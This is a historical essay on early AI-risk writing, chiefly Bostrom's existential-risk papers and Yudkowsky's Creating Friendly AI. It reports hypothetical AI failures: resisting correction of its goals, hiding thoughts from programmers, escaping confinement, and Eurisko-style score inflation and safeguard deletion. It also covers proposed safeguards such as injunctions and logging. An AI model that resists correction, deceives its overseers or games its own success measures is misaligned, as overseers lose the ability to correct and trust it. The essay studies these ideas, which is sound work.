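# Existential risk studies and Friendly AI: two early accounts of AI danger, 2001 to 2008, and their influence

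## The people, ideas and institutions behind the two accounts

Existential risk studies and Friendly AI are two early bodies of writing, both formed between 2001 and 2008, about how advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated AI as one of many threats to humanity, alongside nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids, and tried to judge how likely each was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, approached it as a design problem and described specific ways a machine's goals could go wrong. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for AI that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without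 harming them.

The account that made people take the danger seriously may well not be the one that gave researchers something to work on. A probability of extinction may alarm readers without suggesting an experiment, and engineers may work for years on a list of design faults that worries no one else.

Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when *Existential Risks* came out, according to a note in Oxford's archive record of the paper, so "Oxford", as his side of this history is often called, is a loose label. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as a lecturer at Yale from 2000 to 2002 and dates his Oxford post from 2003, though the copy of the paper on his own website has "Oxford University" under his name. Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013.

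### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. This excludes a machine like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. A superintelligence would also have to outdo the best physicists, novelists and negotiators.

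The usual reason for expecting such a thing to arrive suddenly comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In December 1958 Good gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in New York State, which IBM printed in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. His main subject was the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. But in one passage he remarked that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". Good thus anticipated both later accounts by raising the threat of extinction and the task of setting the machine's goals.

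Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good turned the remark into an argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

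This short deduction proves less than "unquestionably" suggests. It follows from the definition that the machine would do better design work than people, but not that each generation would arrive faster than the last, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Good offered only a conjecture on that point, that once someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He also took up an objection from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

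Good was also hopeful about ultraintelligent machines. He opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, and he tried to estimate its value in money. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he allowed that "the sign is uncertain".

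By 1970 Good was giving more thought to control. Some people had proposed keeping a hand on the power switch. Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who wouldn't mind losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. He thought people would have to watch the machine's "motivation" instead, as they do with politicians. Luke Muehlhauser quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of the early literature that he posted as lukeprog (2012) while running the Singularity Institute. The timeline begins with Samuel Butler's 1863 call for war to the death against machines, and Muehlhauser concluded that these ideas grew slowly as they passed from person to person.

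In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this change the "Singularity" and compared it to the rise of human life on Earth. He did not believe that confining the machine would work. He compared its position to that of a person under house arrest whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

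### Goal systems

If neither a locked room nor a power switch can restrain such a machine, much depends on what it is trying to do. A goal system is the part of an AI that holds its aims and ranks possible actions by how well they serve them. Yudkowsky started with the example of a thermostat, which turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, and so steers the house towards 73. The thermostat has no picture of the world, but a mind, as he described it, has one picture of how things are and another of how it wants them to be. It picks the actions that it predicts will lead from the first to the second. Its behaviour therefore depends on its beliefs as much as on its wishes, so a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

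A supergoal is a goal the system pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is one it pursues only as a step towards another goal. Yudkowsky's example is a commuter who opens the car door to get into the car, gets into the car to drive to work, and drives to work to do a job and earn money. The system should stop pursuing a subgoal as soon as the subgoal no longer serves its purpose. If the commuter loses the car keys and takes the train, he or she no longer has any reason to open the car door.

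He illustrated this with numbers. Suppose a system rates a future with outcome A at 23.75 and a future without it at 8.94. The value of A to the system is the difference, 14.81. If an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E has a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the value of A drops to 10.06, the value of E drops to 8.35 without anyone having to edit it. He saw subgoals as a kind of shortcut. Given enough computing power, a mind could do without them and work out from scratch how far every possible action would serve the supergoals.

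Yudkowsky assumed that any real-world AI would have goals in roughly this sense, because a system that chose by some arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in alphabetical order, would keep undoing its own work. The scheme described something engineers might build. He acknowledged that it fit humans rather badly, and described the human case as a "godawful mess". A person's supergoals might be declared principles, emotions, or pleasure and pain, depending on how one looked at the person.

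### Probabilities for things that have never happened

Bostrom's list of threats called for subjective probabilities, because nobody can count past human extinctions the way an insurer counts house fires. A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief, stated as a number, and it doesn't require frequency data. Bostrom gave the example of President Kennedy, who is supposed to have once put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy had no past nuclear wars to count, so the figure expressed his own belief, though he was very well placed to judge.

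For Bostrom, something can be a risk even if it later proves physically impossible. Before the first atomic explosion, some of those involved worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but Bostrom still counts this as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time, and people can only act on what they know.

Such numbers are hard to check. A bet ordinarily shows how firmly someone holds a belief, but Bostrom pointed out that it would be foolish to bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect. The eminence of the person making an estimate is not much of a guide to its accuracy either. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who helped to shape early American nuclear strategy, reportedly thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Good, who defended subjective probability when most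 statisticians rejected it, had already complained that writers on artificial intelligence sometimes overlooked how hard it is to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred.

### The transhumanist setting

Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. Much of the existing discussion took place on email lists. The best known, the Extropians list, started in 1991. It drew transhumanists, who wanted people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits and expected it to overcome ageing, scarcity and the limits of the human brain. According to lukeprog, the list hosted hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. It is hard to trace who took which ideas from whom, because subscribers had agreed to keep messages from the early years private.

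Both men were active in this world. Bostrom was the lead author of a *Transhumanist FAQ* in 1999. On 1 January 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky posted a document with the title "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians list and two others. A further list, SL4, opened that February for talk of superintelligent AI and existential risk. (The letters stand for "Shock Level Four".)

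The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology, gave the same people a place to meet. Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of a paper on AI design in time for its May 2000 gathering, and Bostrom presented an early version of *Existential Risks* at its gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. Its chairman, K. Eric Drexler, supplied a line of praise for the front of Yudkowsky's 2001 document. The institute's audience was friendly and already used to thinking decades ahead about machines that did not exist, so its approval is poor evidence that either account could persuade anyone else.

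The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, a book on the science and ethics of human extinction, with Routledge in 1996. Bostrom called it excellent and referred readers to it for more detail on several of his own scenarios. Leslie was also a leading advocate of the Doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. On this view, being born as early as we were would be unlikely if trillions of people were still to come, so we should think early extinction more likely than we otherwise would. Bostrom worked on the argument for years and concluded that it might be sound in theory but that its conditions do not hold in our actual case.

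In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the future doesn't need us" in *Wired*. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans extinct, and urged scientists to give up the most dangerous research. The essay caused a public controversy that no mailing list could have. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky accepted Joy's remedy. Bostrom, who had discussed these matters with Joy, thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential. On the contents page of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky put minus signs next to "Relinquishment" and "Regulation".

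### Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Bostrom, who was born in Sweden, had a wide-ranging academic career. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists degrees covering philosophy, physics, mathematical logic and computational neuroscience, the last of them a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics in 2000. By then he had published on the Doomsday argument in *Mind*, one of the main philosophy journals, and written a paper on how long superintelligence might take to arrive. After Yale he held a British Academy fellowship at Oxford from 2003 to 2005. He then became founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and stayed until it closed in April 2024.

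Yudkowsky had no such credentials. Born in September 1979, he wrote the first version of an essay on the Singularity at seventeen, and Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes him as "mostly self-educated". In July 2000, when he was twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who also funded it. In its first years the institute aimed both to build AI and to make it safe. Its tax filings, as quoted by Timelines, gave its mission as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Wikipedia draws a sharper division, between an original purpose of speeding up AI and a turn to managing risks from 2005. Yudkowsky's own opinions were still changing in the institute's early years. According to Timelines, he realised sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow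 human morality.

Bostrom could send his work to journals with anonymous referees, while Yudkowsky published through a charity he had helped found and circulated drafts among people he knew from the mailing lists. On 18 April 2001, in a message with the subject line "'Friendly AI' appears at last!", he offered the Extropians a draft of the work for comment. He had meant to write a small companion to his paper on AI design, but after eight months it was more than twice as long as the rest of that paper. He released the official version 1.0 on 15 June. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* refers readers to the earlier version 0.9 when it discusses badly programmed superintelligence.

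## 2001: the catalogue of failures in Creating Friendly AI

The draft of *Creating Friendly AI* that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians in April 2001 already listed ways an AI could go wrong. Its table of contents marks five entries "FoF", for "failure of Friendliness", his term for a scenario in which a supposedly benevolent AI does harm. The five are non-malicious mistake, autonomic blindness, subgoal stomp and two discussions of wireheading. All of them reappear in version 1.0, which was finished that June and runs to about 280 pages, including a 46-page glossary.

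In one recurring story, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2001. A proof may need a great deal of computing power, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone. Yudkowsky often heard versions of this story from people who doubted that Friendly AI could work. He thought most of them were worried for the wrong reasons, and he tried to separate the failures a designer could address from those that came from folklore and films.

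### The Devil's Contract

Yudkowsky called folktales about wishes that go wrong "Devil's Contract" problems. In one, a man asks a djinn for a long life and becomes a Galápagos tortoise. Yudkowsky pictured a wish as a region in the space of everything its words could mean, with the readings the person had in mind near the middle and readings that fit only the words at the edges. A servant can arrive at a reading on the edge in two ways. In what he called the diabolic version, it resents taking orders and misreads the wish on purpose. In the golemic version, it can't tell a sensible reading from a silly one, like the golem in a Terry Pratchett novel that polishes dishes until they are as thin as paper.

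Yudkowsky thought most stories about AI were diabolic and gave the machine a human motive it would not have. People resent exploitation because, for millions of years, tribal politics strongly influenced who got food and mates. An instinct like that is intricate machinery that took evolution a very long time to build, and it won't appear in source code unless somebody writes it. His example was punching an AI in the nose. The AI might work out that hitting back would serve its goals, but it would hit back only when that was true. People kept telling him that the AI would then give itself an instinct for retaliation, because instincts are faster. He answered that the instinct might save a millisecond, but it would also make the AI hit people when its own present goals called for not doing so. He thought the same about selfishness, which evolution added to human minds and which a programmer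 would have to add to an artificial one.

This argument doesn't rule out the golemic version, which needs no resentment. But Yudkowsky thought people drew the wrong lesson from that version when they tried to write ever more careful wishes, with a clause for every special case. A person who decides to cross a street doesn't worry about misreading the decision as a plan to pave the street over, or to spend a lifetime crossing it. The Riemann story upsets an audience because they and the storyteller already know that a proof isn't worth killing people for. Yudkowsky suggested that if designers could give an AI whatever lets humans make that judgement, they might not need the clauses.

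This is a fairly convincing argument against the resentful machine, but the disaster in the Riemann story doesn't require resentment. An indifferent AI that sought enough computing power would also destroy the solar system. Yudkowsky made this point some forty pages later when he discussed convergent subgoals, which are intermediate aims, such as becoming more capable, that help with almost any final goal. A system with an arbitrary goal will aim for a future that contains a capable agent sharing that goal. Its own survival is a simple way of arranging that, though a twin arriving from the star Aldebaran would do equally well. His list of convergent subgoals to avoid includes turning the solar system, human bodies included, into computers. Even a minute benefit to the AI's goal is enough reason to do this if nothing in its goals gives any value to how things are now.

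He didn't regard this as a "killer problem". An AI pursues a convergent subgoal only because it serves the supergoal, so an AI that cared about people would see nothing to gain from dismantling them. Some supergoals don't produce the usual subgoals. An AI whose supergoal is to shut itself down, for example, won't try to survive. He even hoped to make use of some convergent subgoals, such as curiosity. The problem is therefore to get the right supergoal into the AI and keep it there.

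### Planning for the worst

Yudkowsky wanted a design that would hold up even if nearly everything else went badly. He called his assumptions "conservative" in the engineer's sense, as when a bridge designer plans for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Someone forecasting the bridge's toll income would instead be conservative by assuming half the expected traffic. Yudkowsky assumed that an AI would reach superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it would have its own advanced nanotechnology and so no need to trade with people, and that it could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried. He also assumed that its programmers would make basic philosophical mistakes and that nobody would be able to shut it down and start again.

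He made these assumptions partly as a safety margin, but also because he believed a very fast takeoff was the most likely course of events. He admitted that assuming too much could make the problem unsolvable. If the system that takes off is stupid enough, for example, perhaps nothing its makers teach it will last.

The first safeguard is the structure of the goal system. Friendliness is the only supergoal, and the AI wants everything else because it predicts that it will lead to Friendliness. Yudkowsky called this a cleanly causal goal system. It contains supergoals, decisions and beliefs, and a subgoal is nothing more than a belief that one event will lead to another. The rule for choosing is the ordinary one of expected value. Say that each supergoal *i* has a desirability *dᵢ*, and that a possible future *w* fulfils it to the degree *fᵢ(w)*. The AI scores an action *a* by adding up over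 all the futures it might lead to:

D(a) = Σ_w P(w | a) × Σ_i dᵢ fᵢ(w)

It then takes the action with the highest score.

An AI of this kind wants to prove the Riemann Hypothesis because somebody asked it to, and it fulfils requests because it predicts that doing so is Friendly. Turning the solar system into computers would kill the person who asked. The AI doesn't have to weigh Friendliness against a desire for computers, because a plan that doesn't lead to Friendliness has no value to it. More computing power usually helps with a proof, and a proof usually pleases the person who asked for it, but a competent reasoner should notice that this plan is an exception.

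For this to work, the programmers have to resist shortcuts. Suppose they want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself instead of helping the people nearby. The shortcut would be to add self-improvement as a second supergoal and value it above Friendliness. Yudkowsky said they should instead work out why they want this and give the AI that reason, which is that a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later.

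### Mistakes of foresight

Even an AI with the right supergoal can fail to foresee what its actions will do. Yudkowsky defined a non-malicious mistake as a goal system's failure to achieve its own supergoals, without any change in them or misunderstanding of them. He gave the example of an AI about to drop a refrigerator out of a third-storey window. To avoid hurting anyone, it has to know that heavy things fall and that people are breakable, and it needs enough computing power to combine those facts. It also has to realise that dropping a refrigerator calls for more thought than opening a bottle of Coke.

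Spotting danger might be hard for a machine. People take in a scene with almost no effort because they have around 10¹⁴ synapses working in parallel. An AI running on 32 fast processors could be several orders of magnitude worse at spotting danger.

His remedy, layered mistake detection, has the AI check for mistakes in stages to save computing power. While making a plan, the AI uses quick rules of thumb that consider only nearby consequences. Once it has a plan, it estimates how far ahead it needs to look, using crude signs such as how much matter the action affects. If it needs to look far ahead, it uses much more computing power to predict the consequences and check whether any are bad. It can also retrace the whole chain from subgoal to supergoal before it acts. In the Riemann case, the action would affect the entire mass of the solar system, which should be enough to trigger the detailed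 check.

Autonomic blindness is an AI's failure to notice the combined effect of many small decisions. An AI that makes thousands of these decisions every second can't look far ahead in each one. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that damages its whole memory through a million decisions, each affecting a 64-kilobyte block, though it would have caught the same action as a single decision. An AI might take apart the solar system one rock at a time in the same way. He didn't expect any AI capable of harming a person to have this problem. In case he was wrong, he suggested sampling the low-level decisions at random to look for large, unexpected patterns, or making every real-world action pass through one conscious checkpoint.

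Habituation is a related lapse, one of the behaviours he thought might emerge in a goal system without anyone designing them. In his example, a programmer asks the AI for the time between 6:22 and 6:53 every evening for eight weeks. When the programmer then asks at 7:13, the AI has got used to starting its answer with "six" and says that it is six-thirteen. An AI can guard against this by tracking where each habit came from, so that it can drop the habit when the reason for it no longer holds. Most habits did not worry him much, but he thought one that crept into decisions about changing the goal system could cause a real catastrophe. The AI should always give those decisions its full attention.

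*Creating Friendly AI* counted non-malicious mistakes among the least frightening failures, because an AI that still wanted to be Friendly would recognise the harm and learn from it, and a more intelligent AI would make fewer mistakes. It also predicted that the less dangerous failures would come first, with a hundred innocent mistakes before the first real failure of Friendliness, and dozens of obvious cases of an AI ceasing to be Friendly before one that nobody noticed.

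This was a guess about frequencies, made before there was any such AI whose mistakes could be counted, and it fits badly with Yudkowsky's other assumptions. If an AI can reach superintelligence in hours, the hundred innocent mistakes and the fatal one might all happen within days. Yudkowsky did describe a "Nightmare Scenario" in which mistakes do not follow the expected order. A young AI accidentally damages its own goal system before it is clever enough to find the error, and the damage is discovered only once the AI is clever enough to hide it from the programmers.

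### Subgoal stomp

A subgoal stomp happens when a subgoal displaces the supergoal it was meant to serve. Yudkowsky classed the Riemann story as a subgoal stomp and saw two ways it could happen. In the first, the AI still has Friendliness as its supergoal but doesn't know enough, or look far enough ahead, to see that taking apart the solar system would hurt the people who live there. This is a non-malicious mistake on a very large scale. He argued that an AI clever enough to rebuild a solar system would notice the harm, and that smaller errors of the same kind would appear in the laboratory first.

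The other way is for the programmers to make the proof itself a supergoal, perhaps the only one. He called this "sheer gibbering stupidity". Copying only the words "prove the Riemann Hypothesis" into the machine, he explained, leaves out that a mathematician who wants a proof also wants someone to tell about it, and doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. He thought people proposed subtler versions of the same thing whenever they tried to make a rule unbreakable by putting it at the top of the goal system. A human promise gains strength from being unconditional, but removing the conditions from a machine's rule only makes the rule insensitive to circumstances.

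Yudkowsky's reassurance about cleverness applies only to an AI that still cares about people. An AI whose only goal is a proof would also notice that people are dying, but it would have no reason to care. This case is arguably the more important half of the entry, yet he gave it a thinner answer, little more than an appeal to programmers not to be reckless. A narrow objective is much easier to write down than a whole morality, so an engineer in a hurry might well choose one.

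### Wireheading

Wireheading is named after the idea of running a wire into the pleasure centre of a brain. In an AI, it means pursuing an internal indicator of success instead of the success it was supposed to indicate. A wireheaded AI given the Riemann problem might mark it as solved again and again, then use up whole planets to store the growing count.

In his first discussion of the subject, Yudkowsky was answering people who argued that in every AI, whichever piece of code announces "goal achieved" must become the system's real goal. He replied that the announcement needn't be an automatic signal like pleasure, since in an AI it could be an ordinary thought. He added that if every mind confused its success counter with its goal, it should also confuse the counter with its beliefs about the counter, and so on without end.

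His main reply was that an AI looking ahead to a future with an enormous pleasure counter would judge that future by its current goals. People imagine it thinking "Oh boy!", but it would think "Uh oh" because the counter would be full and those goals unfulfilled.

The second discussion begins with a real case. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. In a 1983 paper that Yudkowsky quoted at length, Lenat described an early rule that quickly earned almost the highest possible score. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually sealed off a small piece of code from them. Another rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted, but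 it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

Yudkowsky called this kind of trouble the oldest problem in Friendly AI. He agreed that sealing off the goal system would work for a young AI, but thought it would not work in the long run for one that could rewrite itself. He preferred to have the programmers tell the AI that any change to its goal system was probably a very bad idea. At first this would have the same effect as Lenat's seal. Later, when the AI could predict the effects of such changes, it could make the good ones.

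By then, Yudkowsky thought, the AI would understand what its goal system was for, and he argued that this isn't circular. It would be circular for a man to say that he has to care about hamburgers because otherwise he would end up with fewer hamburgers. But someone who refuses a lobotomy because he values his intelligence isn't arguing in a circle, even though he uses his frontal lobes to decide, because the brain that holds a goal is different from the goal itself.

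Eurisko is the only case in the catalogue that involved a working program. It showed that a program could learn to inflate its own score with no malice and very little intelligence, and researchers have since found the same in trained systems. Lenat's crude fix worked, but nobody could try the one Yudkowsky proposed because it required a program that understood the purpose of its own goals, and none existed.

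### Rules for an AI that doesn't yet understand them

A young AI may need protection from dangers it can't foresee, so Yudkowsky proposed injunctions, which are rules the AI follows even when its own view of the situation suggests it needn't. He compared them to leaving for the airport thirty minutes early. The extra time is usually wasted, but occasionally it keeps the traveller from missing the flight, often because of a problem they would never have thought of. In the Riemann case, an injunction against any irreversible action on that scale would stop the plan even if the AI had somehow forgotten about the people.

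In Creating Friendly AI, an ethical injunction allows no exceptions because the AI is more likely to break it wrongly than rightly. Yudkowsky's main example was that the AI should never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. He argued that most young AIs that decide to hide something will have gone wrong, and that a Friendly AI can work this out in advance and apply it to itself. It should therefore be willing to help build safeguards against its own future versions.

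One safeguard was a "flight recorder", which would log every input precisely enough for the programmers to reconstruct any past moment of the AI's thinking. Yudkowsky expected this to cost more than the Singularity Institute could afford. A "poor man's" version would write readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to storage that the AI couldn't alter, so that an intention to hide something would be recorded before the AI hid anything.

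Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI that had already stopped being Friendly probably wouldn't care about injunctions. It is also hard to say when injunctions should end, because a mature AI ought to be able to set aside the rule against concealment, but a young one can't safely decide that it has become mature. He thought it would be enough to require superhuman intelligence and a good margin for error, because an AI has none of the vanity that leads people to overrate themselves. An AI may lack that vanity if somebody writes it by hand, with no human failings in it.

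### Treating the goal as a guess

These safeguards still depend on the programmers having chosen the right supergoal, and Yudkowsky considered it nearly certain that they would make mistakes. An AI that takes its supergoals to be correct by definition will resist any attempt to fix them. Suppose it has three supergoals and the programmers want to delete one. The AI predicts that if it lets them, its future self will pursue only the other two. By its present standards, that would fulfil two goals out of three and refusing would fulfil all three, so it refuses.

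His solution was to have the AI treat its stated goal as evidence about the goal the programmers were trying to state. He called this external reference semantics. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. This gives the AI a reason to listen to the programmers, since they can help it improve the description.

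He also calculated how much a single remark from the programmers should change the AI's confidence that an action is Friendly. In his example, the action is Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds and unFriendly in the other 10,000. The programmers say "Friendly" in 72,000 of the worlds where that is true, and in 100 where it is false. Hearing them say it raises the AI's confidence from 90% to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86%. They correctly say "unFriendly" in 9,000 worlds and wrongly in 9, so that remark would raise the chance that the action is unFriendly from 10% to 99.9%. One remark nearly settles the question because the AI believes that the programmers would very rarely make it if it weren't true. Even their silence slightly raises the chance that the action is Friendly. The figures are only illustrative, and he admitted that he had pulled a matching set elsewhere in the document "out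 of a hat".

An AI like this would treat "prove the Riemann Hypothesis" as a clue to what somebody wants, so it would have a reason to ask before it dismantled anything. Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with comic conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The first AI immediately starts turning the universe into copies of the programmer. After a patch makes the programmer's satisfaction its real goal, the AI offers to rewire his brain until he is satisfied with everything. A better-designed AI accepts the correction, but has already transformed the Midwest. Only the fourth version checks with the programmer before acting.

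The offer to rewire the programmer's brain shows how the scheme can fail. If "what the programmers meant" in practice means whatever signals change the AI's goals, then producing those signals becomes the goal, and the AI can achieve it by controlling them. Yudkowsky warned about this, and said that a number isn't a probability just because it is called one.

So the AI also needs to know where the programmers' opinions come from. Yudkowsky calls anything that produces or changes a person's moral conclusions a "shaper". For example, most of us would refuse to give the requests of people with certain surnames half the usual weight, partly because we see no reason to and partly because we think people are morally equal. Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI reasons of this kind along with the conclusions. Then if a programmer got a wrong answer by combining a sound principle with a mistaken belief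 about the facts, the AI could keep the principle, correct the belief and find the right answer.

An "anchor" marks a belief that the programmers hold without being sure they know all their reasons for it. For example, a programmer might feel that nobody should use up even an uninhabited planet to prove a theorem, but have only a poor argument for this. If she enters the belief as an anchor and the argument fails, the AI will look for another reason she may have had instead of simply dropping the belief.

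Causal validity semantics extends this treatment to the whole goal system. The AI examines what caused it to have its present goals and code, and whether those were the right sort of cause. It treats a line of code only as evidence that a human once thought the line was a good idea. If a typing error or radiation had put "prove the Riemann Hypothesis" among its supergoals, the AI could trace the goal to its source and remove it. Yudkowsky still called this part "causal rewrite semantics" in the April draft. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, the idea would let an AI recover even from an error in the notion of shapers and anchors, or in the basic design of its goal system.

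The AI has to use its existing goal system to judge that same system, and Yudkowsky accepted that some of this circularity might be unavoidable. A young AI also trusts the programmers largely because they have told it that they are trustworthy. If it catches them in a lie, it has reason to doubt everything else they taught it, including the methods it would use to check their claims.

Above all, these safeguards require a lot of philosophical skill, and Yudkowsky wouldn't bet on a young AI having enough. He granted that what it had learned about shapers might be "still basically useless" when a hard takeoff first became possible. His stopgap, according to the *Creating Friendly AI* summary, was a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the AI to hold off while they catch up. But an AI has to be fairly Friendly already to agree. The deepest safeguards might therefore be missing when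 he thought everything depended on them.

### Policy without odds

The contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* marks the policy option "Selective support" with a plus sign, and regulation and relinquishment with minus signs. According to the summary, which gives some of the reasoning behind the policy chapter, AI differs from other powerful technologies because its makers can give it a conscience. A successful Friendly AI would also help people deal with whatever dangers came next, so giving up AI would mean losing that help.

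*Creating Friendly AI* also argues that faster computers make AI easier to build relative to Friendly AI, because a project with enough hardware might produce AI by brute force, with little understanding, but could not produce Friendliness that way. Yudkowsky was particularly worried about projects that might breed AIs by blind evolution. He considered this method unsafe and feared that such projects might attract ten times the money and hardware of their nearest equals. However, he expected Friendliness to add only a little to the work of building an AI, and he thought projects would be more likely to take it into account if more academics knew about it.

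Someone who believed all this would understandably want to help the careful projects instead of stopping everybody. That conclusion was also convenient for the Singularity Institute, which intended to build such an AI itself. The point about computing power could equally support limits on hardware.

Yudkowsky did not say in the catalogue how likely any of the failures was, or estimate the chance that AI would end in catastrophe. He came closest when he compared an AI that runs a city's traffic, which can endanger a few million people, with one that has advanced nanotechnology, which could affect billions of lives and the whole future. He wrote that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the second should weigh as much as the certainty of the first. He added that he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, and concluded only that designers should prepare for the bigger case.

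The catalogue doesn't estimate how likely each failure is. A designer can do without these estimates by planning for the worst case, since a bridge that can carry tanks can also carry minivans. But someone deciding whether to spend money on AI or on asteroids needs some idea of how likely each disaster is.

### How much of this was engineering

The catalogue does resemble engineering in how it analyses failures. A short-sighted AI, an AI with the proof as its only supergoal and an AI obsessed with its own counter might all ruin the solar system, but Yudkowsky saw that they would need different repairs. He suggested what those repairs might be and, in some cases, what warning signs to look for. A reader could disagree with a particular entry and try to improve on it, which is hard to do with a general warning that machines might turn against us.

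*Creating Friendly AI* contains no code, theorems or experiments. Yudkowsky was suspicious of formal methods, and his "Law of Pragmatism" stated that any kind of thinking that can be put into mathematics is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. When he wanted a general result about convergent subgoals, he wrote that there was "probably a theorem" to that effect, without proving one.

The safeguards also assume an AI in which programmers can write down the supergoal and trace the links from it to every subgoal. Yudkowsky based this design on his own theory of how to build an AI, set out in a companion paper, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, and nobody had built such an AI. In a system that learns its behaviour from examples, the supergoal may not be written down anywhere. He did mention neural networks that can't inspect their own workings, but he listed them among the easier cases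 because they wouldn't have the skill to rewrite their goals or resist correction.

*Creating Friendly AI* does describe one kind of test, the "wisdom tournament", in which the AI would work out how it would have behaved if it had lacked some of its knowledge, held false moral beliefs, or even had an instinct to kill, and whether it would still have been Friendly. The obvious way to find out is to run an altered copy, but Yudkowsky thought this "vastly unsafe" and wasn't sure how to avoid the problem. The tests of Friendliness also required a mature AI, so they couldn't show in 2001 whether the catalogue was right.

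## 2001 to 2003: Bostrom's papers on existential risk and superintelligence

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom offered a way to compare dangers as different as AI and asteroids. He measured a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. He combined scope and intensity in a grid of six squares.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
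|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

An outcome can be terminal without killing anyone. For one person it could be life in prison, and for humanity it could be a collapse that permanently rules out the kind of future people hope for. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk either, though it might be terminal for the cities involved.

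In the journal version, Bostrom gave four reasons for treating existential risks separately. People can't learn to prevent them by trial and error, because there is no second attempt. Our institutions and sense of fear developed around wars and plagues that humanity survived, so they may not be much help. Protection benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so markets will probably supply too little. The harm is also much greater if we count future generations.

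### Where AI appears in the list

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, partly named after the end of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". A "bang" is a sudden extinction, accidental or deliberate. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach what he called posthumanity, a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives. In a "shriek", they reach it, but in a form with very little of what would have been possible and desirable. A "whimper" is a gradual loss of everything we value, perhaps because beings that spend time on play can't compete with beings that only work.

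These classes depend on transhumanist values. Someone who is content with human life as it is may not see a crunch as a disaster. For Bostrom, a world that never developed advanced technology would have suffered an existential disaster, so permanently giving up dangerous inventions could not be the safe choice.

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, by which he meant self-copying robots the size of bacteria that could eat the biosphere. Nuclear war was second, and third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus and well ahead of asteroids. He said he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion.

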